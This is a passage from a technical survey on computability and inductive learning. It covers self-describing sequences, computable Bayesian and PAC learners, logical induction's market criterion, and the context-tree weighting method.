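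Some families that are easy to learn don't meet this condition. One example is the family of self-describing sequences. Given a numbering of all programs, a sequence is self-describing if it begins with *k* 0s and a 1 and program *k* computes it. A learner that may hang can learn every such sequence with a single mistake. It predicts 0s until the first 1 appears, counts the 0s to find *k*, and then runs program *k* to predict the rest.

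No computable learner that always answers can do this. A programmer can write a program that uses its own number, so for any such learner there is a program that prints as many 0s as its own number, then a 1, and then the opposite of each of the learner's predictions. This sequence is self-describing, and the learner gets every bit after the first 1 wrong.

The learner that may hang succeeds because it relies on a promise that program *k* will always produce another bit, instead of testing whether it will, which no algorithm can do. If the data violate the promise, the learner may wait forever.

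Few natural sequences begin with the number of a program that computes them, so this may look like a coding trick. Belot answers this objection with a method that Podnieks published in 1975. Its error rate falls to zero on every computable sequence. After *n* bits, the method runs the first $\log_2 n$ programs in parallel, waits until one of them has reproduced all the data and printed another bit, and predicts that bit. Each program can cause only one error. If the 20th program computes the sequence, the method may fail throughout the first million bits or so, but over the first billion bits it fails at most about 0.1% of the time. An adversarial program can force an error at every step from a computable learner that always answers. It can also force infinitely many errors from Podnieks's method, but it has to print longer and longer stretches between them.

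### Bayesian learners

Osherson, Stob and Weinstein (1988), in *Mechanical learners pay a price for Bayesianism*, showed that a standard rule of rationality can make a computable learner fail. They call a learner Bayesian if it changes its hypotheses by conditioning on the accumulated evidence and calculates the new probabilities with Bayes's theorem. They describe a single problem of inductive inference for which four things are true:

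- Some uncomputable Bayesian learner solves it.
- Some computable learner that is not Bayesian solves it.
- Some computable learner behaves as a Bayesian on it.
- No computable Bayesian learner solves it.

So the problem is within reach of Bayesians and within reach of computable learners, but a learner that is both must fail.

Belot reports an observation by Cory Juhl that explains why this happens in Gold's setting. If each hypothesis is a program that prints a definite sequence, the data either refute it or fit it perfectly. Conditioning removes the refuted hypotheses and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so their order never changes. A Bayesian who always names the most probable hypothesis therefore works down a fixed list. To do this by algorithm, she must be able to check each hypothesis against the data, so her list must leave out programs that hang. It then cannot cover all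 the self-describing sequences. A learner without a prior can identify them by counting the *k* opening 0s and naming program *k*.

Computable Bayesians do better at predicting the next bit, though with a drawback. Belot shows that for any computable learner, even one that sometimes hangs, some computable prior favours whichever bit the learner predicts. The prior first gives 0 a probability of one half. If the learner predicts a 0 after *k* steps, the probability becomes $1/2 + 1/10^{k+1}$, and if it predicts a 1, the probability becomes $1/2 - 1/10^{k+1}$. A prediction that takes three steps moves the probability to 0.5001 or 0.4999. The prior is computable even where the learner hangs, because longer calculations change the probability less, so an algorithm can stop waiting once any further change would be too small to matter at the required precision.

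This Bayesian can favour the correct bit at every step and still learn almost nothing by the measure used for *M*. She never gives a bit a probability above 0.51, so she incurs at least 0.97 bits of log loss per step. Belot proves that part of this loss is unavoidable. If a computable prior's probability for the correct bit approaches 1 on every sequence in a family, then some computable learner that always answers can learn the family. For the self-describing sequences, a computable prior that always ends up favouring the correct bit must sometimes give that bit a probability arbitrarily close to one half, however much data has come in. Such a prior also cannot give probability 1 to the sequence being computable, even if the reasoner knows that it is.

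### Conditional probabilities that no algorithm can compute

Bayesian learners also need to condition on what they observe. If a computable prior over sequences gives every finite string a positive probability, conditioning is computable because each prediction is a ratio of two computable numbers. Nathanael Ackerman, Cameron Freer and Daniel Roy proved in 2011 that when the observation is an exact real number, the conditional distribution can be uncomputable even if the joint distribution is computable.

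A simplified example shows how this can happen. Someone secretly picks program *n* with probability $2^{-n}$ and then generates the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. Each digit is a fair coin flip, except that if program *n* finishes after exactly *k* steps, digit *k* is a 1 with probability 1/3. A computer can generate these digits because it only has to run program *n* for *k* steps before it produces digit *k*.

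Suppose an observer knows the whole number and wants to compare program *n* with a program that she knows never finishes. If program *n* never finishes either, the digits leave the odds between them unchanged. If it does finish, the special digit multiplies the odds by 4/3 when it is a 0 and by 2/3 when it is a 1. An algorithm that calculated the exact conditional probabilities could tell these three cases apart and so solve the halting problem.

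An observer who has read only the first thousand digits can calculate her probabilities exactly. She can update them as she reads more, but she can't tell whether a later digit will change the odds for a given program. Ackerman, Freer and Roy also showed that conditioning becomes computable again if the measurement includes independent noise with a smooth, computable density. Real instruments have some noise, so their noncomputability result probably matters more for exact conditioning rules than for actual measurements.

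### Kelly on uncomputability and induction

The philosopher Kevin Kelly thinks results like these belong to the problem of induction itself. *Computational Epistemology*, a Carnegie Mellon University page on this research programme, compares Hume's question whether bread will always nourish with the question whether a program will run forever. In both cases, a single event can refute a "yes", but no finite amount of observation can prove it. The page likens the sequence of observations to an endless noodle, which is too long to fit in the mouth, and the program to a sweet that fits but never dissolves, so nobody can finish either.

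*Uncomputability* (Kelly 2004) therefore recommends the same approach to both problems. When no method can be infallible, an inquirer should use one that converges to the truth without indicating when it has done so, and should prefer simple answers. For example, she can assume that a program will run forever and change her mind only if she sees it finish. She then changes her mind at most once and ends up with the right answer. A reviewer of *Uncomputability* remarked that the comparison would not surprise computability theorists, and Kelly credits the basic idea to Putnam and Gold.

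The blog post *Computability and induction and ideal rationality and the simpsons* quotes Kelly's more controversial claim, that computational learning theory "shows its superiority over ideal theories of rationality" once computable agents replace ideal ones. He means that a rule that is harmless for an ideal reasoner can prevent a computable one from finding the truth. The 1988 theorem gives one example, and the rule that a conjecture must always fit the data is another. An ideal learner loses nothing by dropping a refuted conjecture at once, but a computable learner may be unable to tell whether its conjecture is refuted, because the program it has conjectured may still be running. Belot cites a 1976 proof by Rolf Wiehagen that computable learners can solve some problems only if they sometimes break this rule.

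These theorems show that following the rules can hurt a learner, but not how often it does, since the known examples tend to use families built for the purpose, such as the self-describing sequences. A scientist usually knows when her theory contradicts the data, and the theorems give her no reason to keep such a theory.

The same rule also affects how much a time limit matters. Leonard Pitt observed in 1989 that requiring a learner to run in polynomial time at each step excludes almost nothing in limit learning, because the learner can repeat its old conjecture while it runs a slow method in the background, a few steps at a time. Suppose the slow method needs $2^m$ steps to process the first *m* bits, and the fast learner spends only *n* steps after the *n*th bit. By the millionth bit, the fast learner has spent about $5 \times 10^{11}$ steps and processed only 38 bits. But if the slow method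 eventually settles on the right program, so does the fast learner. Postponing work no longer succeeds in general if every conjecture must fit all the data, because the old conjecture may not fit the new bits. It doesn't help with prediction either, because the next bit arrives whether or not the calculation has finished.

### Theories with uncomputable predictions

Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, asked whether an algorithm could refute a false theory with certainty even if no algorithm could derive the theory's predictions. They note that a program that tries to derive such predictions must fail on infinitely many of them. If it failed on only finitely many, a programmer could correct those with a lookup table, and the predictions would be computable.

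An algorithm can nevertheless refute some of these theories. Take a theory that predicts, for every *n*, the number of steps program *n* takes to finish, or 0 if it never finishes. No algorithm can derive all these predictions. But if the observed number is 500, a computer can run program *n* for 500 steps and reject the theory unless the program finishes on exactly the 500th. If the observed number is 0, the computer can keep running the program and reject the theory if it ever finishes. The computer will detect any false prediction in a finite time, though it may never confirm a true one.

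The example depends on allowing arbitrarily large numbers as observations. If every observation is instead a single bit and the theory predicts one definite sequence, an algorithm that can refute every departure from the theory can also derive its predictions. To find a particular bit, it tests all strings of a given length, increasing the length and running time until all the strings it has not refuted agree on that bit.

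### Learning from random examples

In limit learning, a learner may make any finite number of mistakes before it settles. In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a stricter standard, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives labelled examples drawn at random from an unknown distribution and must produce a rule for labelling new ones. It PAC learns a class of rules if some number of examples guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its rule is at most $\varepsilon$ less accurate than the best rule in the class. That number may depend on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ but not on the distribution.

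The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that label all numbers from some threshold upwards 1, and all other numbers 0, has VC dimension 1. Its rules can give a single point either label, but none of them can label the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0. A class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, and a learner for such a class need only choose a rule from it that makes the fewest errors on the examples.

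This theorem treats the learner as an arbitrary function. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) studies a definition that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2020, which requires the learner to be an algorithm that always finishes and outputs a computable rule from the class. Some simple classes have no such learner. Suppose a class contains the rule that always gives a 0 and, for each program that finishes, a rule that gives a 1 to that program's number and a 0 to every other number. Its VC dimension is 1, because no rule gives a 1 to two numbers. Now suppose the learner sees only copies of the number *n* with the label 1. If program *n* finishes, the learner has to choose the rule that gives *n* a 1. If it doesn't, every rule gives *n* a 0. An algorithm could therefore use the learner's choice to determine whether any given program finishes,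 which no algorithm can do.

A learner that may choose rules from outside the class escapes this problem, since it can always use the rule that gives a 1 only to *n*. According to *Find a witness or shatter* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues left open whether a computable learner with this freedom can learn every PAC-learnable class. It can't, and a diagonal argument shows why:

1. Take any computable learner and any number of examples *m*, and reserve a block of 2*m* numbers for this pair.
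2. The learner sees at most *m* of the numbers in the block. Averaged over all possible labellings, it mislabels half of the unseen numbers, so for some labelling its expected error is at least 1/4.
3. A program can find such a labelling by running the learner on every possible sample from the block. Add a rule to the class that uses this labelling on the block and gives a 0 everywhere else.
4. Do the same for every learner and every *m*. If a learner hangs, its block may never receive a rule.

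Every computable learner that always answers now fails for every *m*, even though some rule in the class labels the block perfectly. The VC dimension is still at most 1, because no rule gives a 1 to numbers in two different blocks, and the rules can label any two numbers in the same block in at most two ways.

Here too, a learner that may fail to halt can rely on a guarantee that the examples fit some rule in the class. A single example labeled 1 then means that its block has a rule, so the search for that rule will end.

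The "witness" in the title *Find a witness or shatter* is a labelling that no rule in the class produces. A VC dimension of at most *k* means that any *k* + 1 points have such a labelling. A computable learner exists exactly when, for some fixed *k*, an algorithm can find such a labelling for any *k* + 1 points. The diagonal argument shows why this condition is necessary. Given a successful computable learner that needs *m* examples, an algorithm can take any 2*m* points and find a labelling on which the learner does badly. No rule in the class can produce that labelling, because the learner would then have done well. The condition is sufficient because an algorithm can use the excluded labellings to define a larger class that it can search.

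Someone using a learner must also know how many examples to collect. Sterkenburg calls a class strongly learnable if an algorithm can calculate a sufficient number. Ackerman, Asilis and colleagues (2021), in *On computable learning of continuous features*, extend computable PAC learning to continuous data. They describe a PAC-learnable class that no computable learner can learn if it must choose rules from the class and the sufficient number of examples must be computable. Zhao (2018), in *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether the classical theorem applies, and counts this against the theorem as an answer to Hume.

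### Learning against an adversary

The examples in PAC learning are random, but in online learning an adversary chooses them. At each step, the adversary names a number, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary reveals the label. The adversary does not have to choose a rule in advance, but some rule in the class must always fit all the labels revealed so far.

The learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. *Computable universal online learning* (Kalociński and Steifer, 2025) gives an example in which even a learner with unlimited computing power fails. The class contains every rule that assigns 1 to only finitely many numbers. Any finite set of labels fits some rule in the class, so the adversary can contradict every prediction.

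In other cases, requiring a computable learner does not change what can be learned. Suppose a program can list the rules in the class, and some learner, computable or not, never makes more than a fixed number of mistakes. Work published in 2023 and 2024 shows that some computable learner then also has a fixed limit on its mistakes.

Kalociński and Steifer prove that this is no longer true if the number of mistakes only has to be finite. Their example uses a tree of binary strings. An algorithm can decide which strings belong to the tree, and the tree has only countably many infinite paths, but at least one of them is uncomputable. For each string in the tree, the class contains the rule given by that string followed by endless 0s. Every rule is therefore computable, but the adversary can follow the uncomputable path forever because each finite part of it fits some rule.

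An ideal learner can go through the countably many sequences that the adversary might follow, always predicting from the first one that fits the data so far, and will eventually stop making mistakes. A computable learner never stops making mistakes on the uncomputable path. If it did, a program could compute that path by storing the labels up to the last mistake and feeding the learner its own predictions to get the rest.

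Kalociński and Steifer showed that, for classes whose rules a program can list, a computable learner exists if and only if a program can list computable rules that include every sequence the adversary could follow. The learner then uses the first rule on the list that fits the data. If the learner may only predict with sequences the adversary could follow, the list must contain exactly those sequences. Some classes have a computable learner but none that meets this extra condition.

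If no program can list a class, computable learners may be able to learn it only when the data must fit the class. In agnostic learning, the adversary may choose any labels, and the learner's average number of mistakes per step must approach that of the best rule in the class. Without computational limits, every class that is learnable when the data fit is also learnable agnostically. Kalociński and Steifer describe a class that computable learners can learn when the data fit, but not agnostically. For every computable learner that always answers, the class contains a sequence that begins with the learner's number, coded in 0s, and then contradicts all of the learner's predictions.

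A learner that is allowed to hang can read the number and calculate the sequence, as with the self-describing sequences. A computable agnostic learner must also handle data that don't fit the class, where the number may belong to a program that hangs and the calculation may never end. Kalociński and Steifer show that the class has no such learner, because it could be turned into one that always answers and makes only finitely many mistakes on the class, which is impossible here. They leave open which classes of this kind have a computable learner when the data are certain to fit.

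## How can a reasoner be uncertain about the results of its own computations?

A forecaster waiting for a program's answer cannot tell whether it will ever come. It seems sensible for her to assign a probability to its coming, much as mathematicians have more or less confidence in an unproved conjecture. But the probability axioms require certainty about every logical truth, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. That includes what a program prints, because its output follows logically from its code.

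*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and the probability axioms require a statement to be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. The reasoner must therefore be as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, she must give it probability zero. A probability of 1/10, the obvious answer for someone who hasn't worked out the digit, violates the axioms in both cases.

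The Solomonoff prior *M* does not represent uncertainty about the results of computations, because its definition takes the output of every program as given. Its weights represent only uncertainty about which program produced the data. If the data are the digits of π, *M* soon predicts each new digit with near certainty, however long the digit takes to compute. A bounded reasoner who knows that the data are the digits of π may still have to guess the next one. The theorems about *M* do not cover her case, because they also assume that the results of all computations are available.

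### Weaker rules for limited reasoners

The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1950 that a person's probabilities may change through thought alone. A chess player who analyses a position for ten minutes can reasonably revise her odds of winning, although the position has not changed. Good later called these dynamic probabilities, and he proposed a weaker form of consistency for people who have not worked out all the consequences of their beliefs.

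In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage complained that the theory of personal probability requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute that digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, published the same year, opens with this remark and proposes tying the axioms to what a person knows. She has to be certain of a logical truth only if she knows that it is one, and until then she may treat its negation as possible.

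Logical omniscience also makes it hard to explain how known facts can support a new theory. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the difference. Physicists took this as strong support for his theory, but in the standard Bayesian account, a fact that is already certain cannot raise the probability of anything. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) proposes that the new evidence was the discovery that the theory implies the fact. It treats "the theory implies the fact" as a separate statement whose probability can lie between 0 and 1.

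Suppose a physicist gives a theory a probability of 0.2. She gives a probability of 0.9 to finding that it implies a known fact if the theory is true, and 0.3 if it is false. Finding the implication then raises the theory's probability to 0.43. If she had swapped the 0.9 and 0.3, it would have lowered the probability to 0.08, and Garber's rules allow both choices. Later philosophers tried to justify the choices that raise the probability, and to cover theories that explain a fact without strictly implying it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticises these versions as unsound or poorly motivated. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that no approach of this kind can work, and that ordinary Bayesian methods already solve the problem.

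In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman suggested assigning probabilities only to a limited set of sentences. The probabilities have to be consistent with a proof only if all its steps are in the set. If the set contains the claim about the digit of π but not the long calculation that settles it, the reasoner can give the claim a probability of 1/10 without breaking any rule. As she calculates, the set grows and she may have to revise her probabilities.

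Hacking's and Gaifman's rules permit a probability of 1/10 that a distant decimal of π is a 7, but they also permit 99/100. Of the first 1,000 decimals, 95 are 7s, which seems a good reason to prefer 1/10. A rule that only limits which proofs a reasoner must respect gives her no way to use this kind of experience.

### Probabilities as prices

In the classic betting argument for the axioms of probability, a bookmaker profits from anyone who breaks them. Eells objected in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that this standard is too high, since the bookmaker can profit just by knowing one logical fact that the other person does not. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the argument but limited the bookmaker to bets he can work out with a fast algorithm.

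"Logical Induction" describes a market with a share for each sentence of a formal language. A share is worth one dollar if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day, an algorithm sets a price between zero and one dollar for each share, and these prices serve as the reasoner's probabilities. A slow process also announces theorems. For example, by day *n* it might have announced every theorem of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

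A trader is a program that decides each day which shares to buy and sell, and its running time on day *n* must be polynomial in *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings under every way of labelling the sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems announced so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and labellings, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

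For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem is proved on day 10, the trader has risked at most 4.50 dollars before then. After that, the trader gains 50 cents a day with no risk, and so exploits the market.

In a simpler market that paid out only when a proof appeared, prices would measure provability, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out. If the axioms settled neither a sentence nor its negation, shares in both would be worthless, although one of the two must be true. Using the labellings to value shares avoids this problem. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once "A or B" is proved, every remaining labelling makes at least one of them true. The trader's shares cost 5 dollars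 and are now worth at least 10, even though neither A nor B will ever be proved.

### What the criterion guarantees

If the price of a share kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. Every price in a logical inductor therefore converges. By similar arguments, the limiting prices obey the probability axioms, and the price of every theorem converges to one dollar.

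A logical inductor can assign a theorem high probability long before its proof appears, whereas a much cruder method, which also gets the theorems right eventually, gives every sentence probability zero until it is proved. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this in general. Running the program on any single input *n* proves it for that input, but the proof may be far too long to find by day *n*. The price on day *n* of "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*" still approaches one dollar as *n* grows. If it fell below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, and repeat, gaining at least 10 cents each time. To make these trades, the trader only has to write down the sentences, not run the program.

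The prices of the three outputs also approach a total of one dollar, even while nobody can tell which output is right. For digits of π too distant to compute in time, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, provided that no efficient rule can pick out digits that are more or less likely than others to be 7s. Nobody has proved that this condition holds for π.

Similar results hold for programs that may never finish. If an efficient method produces a series of programs that all finish, the price on day *n* of "program *n* finishes" approaches one dollar. If it produces a series of programs that never finish, the price on day *n* of "program *n* finishes within *f(n)* steps" approaches zero for every computable function *f*, however fast it grows. The waiting forecaster can therefore assign reasonable probabilities to whether such programs finish without solving the halting problem,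 although the theorems apply to long series of programs and give no guarantee about any particular one.

### How the algorithm sets the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also describe an algorithm that meets the criterion. In outline, it works as follows:

1. List every pair of a program and a time limit that is polynomial in *n*. If a program hasn't produced a valid order when its time runs out, it makes no trade that day. The list includes every permitted trader, and programs that hang do no harm.
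2. For each trader and each whole number *b*, make a copy that scales down its orders so that it can never lose more than *b* dollars.
3. Combine the copies into a single pool. The trader in place *k* joins on day *k*, and the pool multiplies the orders of its copy with budget *b* by $2^{-k-b}$. With these weights, the pool can never lose more than 2 dollars in total.
4. On day *n*, find prices at which the pool's orders gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, whichever sentences are true.

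The fourth step requires traders to change their orders continuously as prices change. An adjustment rule raises the price of every share the pool wants to buy and lowers the price of every share it wants to sell, keeping prices between zero and one dollar. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys only at one dollar and sells only at zero, so it cannot gain. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices that are close enough.

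The pool's total gain therefore stays below one dollar. If some trader could exploit the market, so could its copy with a large enough budget. That copy's gains would grow without limit even after the pool scaled them down, and the other copies could lose at most two dollars, so the pool would eventually gain more than one dollar. So no permitted trader can exploit the market.

### A sentence about its own price

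Gödel showed how to build sentences that refer to themselves, so for each *n* there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below 50 cents. If the price that day is 40 cents, the sentence is true and a buyer gains 60 cents. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false and a seller gains 60 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would gain at least 50 cents at any price.

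The continuity rule excludes this trader. A permitted trader could buy ten shares at 49 cents and sell ten at 51, but it would have to change its order gradually between those prices, so at some price it would not trade. If the *n*th sentence's price on day *n* were below 49 cents or above 51 on infinitely many days, such a trader would exploit the market. The same holds for any narrower range around 50 cents, so the price tends to 50 cents.

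Putnam's diagonal sequence can be built from a logical inductor's market prices. Let the *n*th sentence say that the *n*th bit of the sequence is 1, and let that bit be 1 if the sentence's price on day *n* is below 50 cents, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can compute this sequence because it can compute the prices. With prices near 50 cents, the market's log loss is about 1 bit per sentence, which is no better than a computable predictor does on the diagonal sequence built against it. Logical induction is consistent with Putnam's result because it sets a weaker standard, under which the reasoner may fail to detect a pattern as long as no permitted trader can profit from the failure.

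The example also shows that a logical inductor cannot run in polynomial time. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could compute these prices. A trader could run it to find out whether the *n*th sentence is true, then place a fixed order to buy or sell one share accordingly. A fixed order doesn't depend on the price, so it satisfies the continuity rule. The trader would gain about 50 cents each time and, if it waited for each bet to settle before placing the next, would exploit the market. No polynomial-time algorithm can compute the speed priors, for much the same reason.

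### Comparing the limit with *M*

A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to observations. Add to the language a series of symbols that do not appear in the axioms, and let the *i*th symbol stand for "the *i*th observed bit is 1". Let $\mathbb{P}_\infty(x)$ be the limiting price of the sentence that says that the observations begin with *x*. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for some positive constant *C* and every string *x*,

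$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(x) > C \cdot M(x).$$

The total log loss of $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ therefore exceeds that of *M* by at most a constant on every sequence. Unlike *M*, $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ has no missing probability.

The reverse inequality fails for every constant. One counterexample uses bits that encode which sentences of arithmetic are true. $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ gives positive probability to the set of all complete and consistent lists of answers that agree with the Peano axioms. *M* gives this set probability zero. Otherwise, a machine fed coin tosses would have a positive chance of printing such a list, and logicians have proved that this chance is zero.

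But $\mathbb{P}_\infty$, like the predictions of *M*, is only limit computable, so a forecaster who relies on it also has to decide when to stop calculating.

No algorithm can compute coherent probabilities for all the sentences of arithmetic. If one could, an algorithm could also go through the sentences one by one and keep each sentence or its negation, whichever seemed more probable given those already kept. This would produce a complete and consistent extension of the Peano axioms, which no algorithm can do. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, found that the probabilities in several natural inductive logics are not even definable by a formula of arithmetic. In the most natural weaker logic, the probabilities are definable but still not computable.

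Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true general claim should approach certainty in it. Garrabrant and colleagues had to give up this property, so in a logical inductor the price of "this program never finishes" stays below one dollar in the limit if the claim is true but the axioms cannot prove it. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable process can approximate beliefs that have Gaifman's property, satisfy a weak form of coherence, and avoid certainty about unsettled sentences.

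### How long is the long run?

The criterion guarantees nothing about any particular day. If every price in a logical inductor were set to zero for the first billion days, the result would still be a logical inductor. There is also no computable bound on how long the prices take to settle. If an algorithm could calculate, for every sentence and degree of precision, a day after which the price stays that close to its limit, $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ would be computable, which it is not.

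The specific algorithm limits what each trader can gain, but the limit is high. A trader in place *k* that never risks more than *b* dollars can gain at most $3 \times 2^{k+b}$ dollars. With a budget of one dollar, the tenth trader can gain at most 6,144 dollars. The millionth trader doesn't act until day 1,000,000, and its limit has more than 300,000 digits.

The calculations for a single day are also too large to carry out in practice. To test a set of prices, the algorithm may have to check every combination of truth values for the sentences in the pool's orders. With 100 sentences there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of sets of prices.

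Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They note that a stricter time limit for the traders, such as a multiple of $n^2$ steps, would reduce the computation needed but leave more patterns undetected. They defend the criterion by pointing out that it implies many properties that earlier authors had proposed separately. That is a good reason to take it seriously as an account of what to aim for, but it doesn't help someone who needs a probability by a deadline. The algorithm also has no way to prioritise the questions that matter for a decision, which Savage had asked for in 1967.

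### Learning from records or from arguments

MacFie (2017) takes a different approach in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, combining Bayesian arguments with the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproven mathematical statements. MacFie accepts that some subjectivity will remain.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) contrasts logical induction with a project that Paul Christiano and colleagues began in 2022. A logical inductor gives more influence to algorithms that have predicted well so far, regardless of how they make their predictions. A heuristic estimator would instead base its estimate on arguments about the quantity being estimated, and presume that two things are independent until an argument shows otherwise.

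Suppose we want to estimate the chance that a number near a million and the number two above it are both prime. About one number in 13.8 is prime in that range, so treating the two as independent gives a chance of about 0.5%. Noticing that the two numbers are either both odd or both even doubles the estimate to about 1%. A logical inductor could reach a similar figure from the record of earlier pairs without anyone noticing the reason. The heuristic approach does not yet have a general theory like the one for logical induction, and the project aims to formalise it.

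The problem also arises for programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove, within a fixed budget, that the other program will cooperate too. FairBot treats a claim that is almost certainly true but too hard to prove in time the same as a false one. A program that used probabilities could distinguish the two, and *Math for AI safety* presents logical induction as one way to supply those probabilities.

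## How do working approximations compare with the ideal?

Forecasting from real data requires replacing *M* with something a computer can run. One option is to keep the definition of *M* but run only short programs for a limited time. Another is to replace the set of all programs with a smaller family of hypotheses whose mixture a computer can calculate exactly. Researchers have also trained neural networks on the output of random programs, hoping the networks will learn to predict as *M* would. No computable method can learn every computable pattern, so it is more useful to compare which of *M*'s properties each approach keeps.

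### Cutting off the search

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) define a version of the prior with three limits. Programs may have at most *L* bits and run for at most *s* steps, and strings may have at most *n* symbols:

$$M_{s,L,n}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,|p| \le L,\; U^s(p) = x*} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The sum runs over the programs whose output after *s* steps begins with *x*. Raising the limits can only add programs, so the value increases towards *M(x)*.

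Direct calculation finds only very simple patterns because the time it takes doubles with each extra bit of program length. Suppose every program gets 1,000 steps on a computer that runs $10^{18}$ steps per second. Trying all programs of up to 60 bits would take about 40 minutes, but trying all those of up to 100 bits would take about 80 million years.

### Mixing context trees

*The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) introduced a much faster method, designed for data compression. It mixes all the rules in which the next bit's probability depends on at most *D* preceding bits. These rules are the laws of finite span that Carnap was willing to consider, up to a chosen maximum span.

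Each rule is a suffix tree, which determines how many previous bits the prediction depends on. In one example, the next bit after a 1 is another 1 with probability 0.1, whatever came earlier. After a 0, the probability of a 1 also depends on the bit before the 0. It is 0.3 if the last two bits were 10, and 0.5 if they were 00. The tree has three leaves, one for each case.

The forecaster knows neither the tree nor the probabilities at its leaves, so the method mixes over both. At a leaf where she has seen *a* 0s and *b* 1s, she gives the next bit probability $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$ of being a 1. This is the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) rule, which resembles Laplace's rule but adds 1/2 to each count instead of 1. Over *n* bits, it loses at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n + 1$ bits more than the best fixed probability chosen with hindsight. Laplace's rule can exceed this bound. After a hundred 1s in a row,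 it has lost 6.7 bits, compared with 4.1 for the KT rule.

Each tree's weight comes from imaginary coin tosses. At the root, a toss determines whether the tree stops, ignoring all earlier bits, or splits into two cases according to the last bit. Each new case gets its own toss, until depth *D*, where the tree stops without one. With a maximum depth of 3, the three-leaf tree needs five tosses, so its weight is 1/32. Rathmanner and Hutter treat the number of tosses as a computable substitute for the tree's Kolmogorov complexity.

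There are 5 trees of depth at most 2 and 458,330 of depth at most 5. For a maximum depth of 24, the number of trees has about three million digits. The method avoids listing them by using a recursion. Let $\mathrm{KT}_s$ be the probability that the KT rule gives to all the bits that have followed the context *s*. Then

$$P_s = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KT}_s + \tfrac12\,P_{0s}\,P_{1s},$$

where 0*s* is the context *s* with a 0 in front of it. At depth *D*, $P_s$ is just $\mathrm{KT}_s$.

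The first term covers the trees that stop at *s*, and the second covers those that split there. $P_{0s}$ and $P_{1s}$ are themselves sums over smaller trees, so multiplying them produces one term for every pair of smaller trees. At the root, the result is exactly the weighted sum over all trees. A new bit affects only the contexts that match the latest data, and there is one of these at each depth. With a maximum depth of 24, the computer therefore updates 25 contexts per bit.

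### One update by hand

With a maximum depth of 1, there are only two trees. One uses no earlier bits, and the other uses only the last bit. Suppose the data so far are 01010, with the first 0 serving only as context.

| Record | Bits in it | Probability so far | After another 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bits that followed a 0 | 1, 1 | 3/8 | 5/16 |
| bits that followed a 1 | 0, 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| all bits, ignoring context | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3/128 | 3/256 |
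| mixture at the root | | 21/256 | 33/512 |

The update works as follows:

1. The KT rule gives two equal bits in a row a probability of 1/2 × 3/4, or 3/8.
2. The recursion gives the root a probability of ½ × 3/128 + ½ × 3/8 × 3/8, or 21/256.
3. A 1 arrives. It follows a 0, so the first record's probability is multiplied by the KT rule's forecast of 5/6. The second record stays the same.
4. The record that ignores context has two 0s and two 1s, so its probability is multiplied by 1/2.
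5. The root's new probability is ½ × 3/256 + ½ × 5/16 × 3/8, or 33/512.

Dividing 33/512 by 21/256 gives 11/14, so the mixture gave the 1 a probability of about 79%, while the tree that ignores context gave it only 50%. The other tree's share of the weight then rose from 6/7 to 10/11.

### What context trees guarantee and what they miss

Compare the method with someone who knows the right tree *S* and the exact probability at each leaf. If the tree has |*S*| leaves and its weight is $2^{-\Gamma(S)}$, the method's regret over *n* bits is at most

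$$\Gamma(S) + |S|\left(\tfrac12\log_2\frac{n}{|S|} + 1\right)$$

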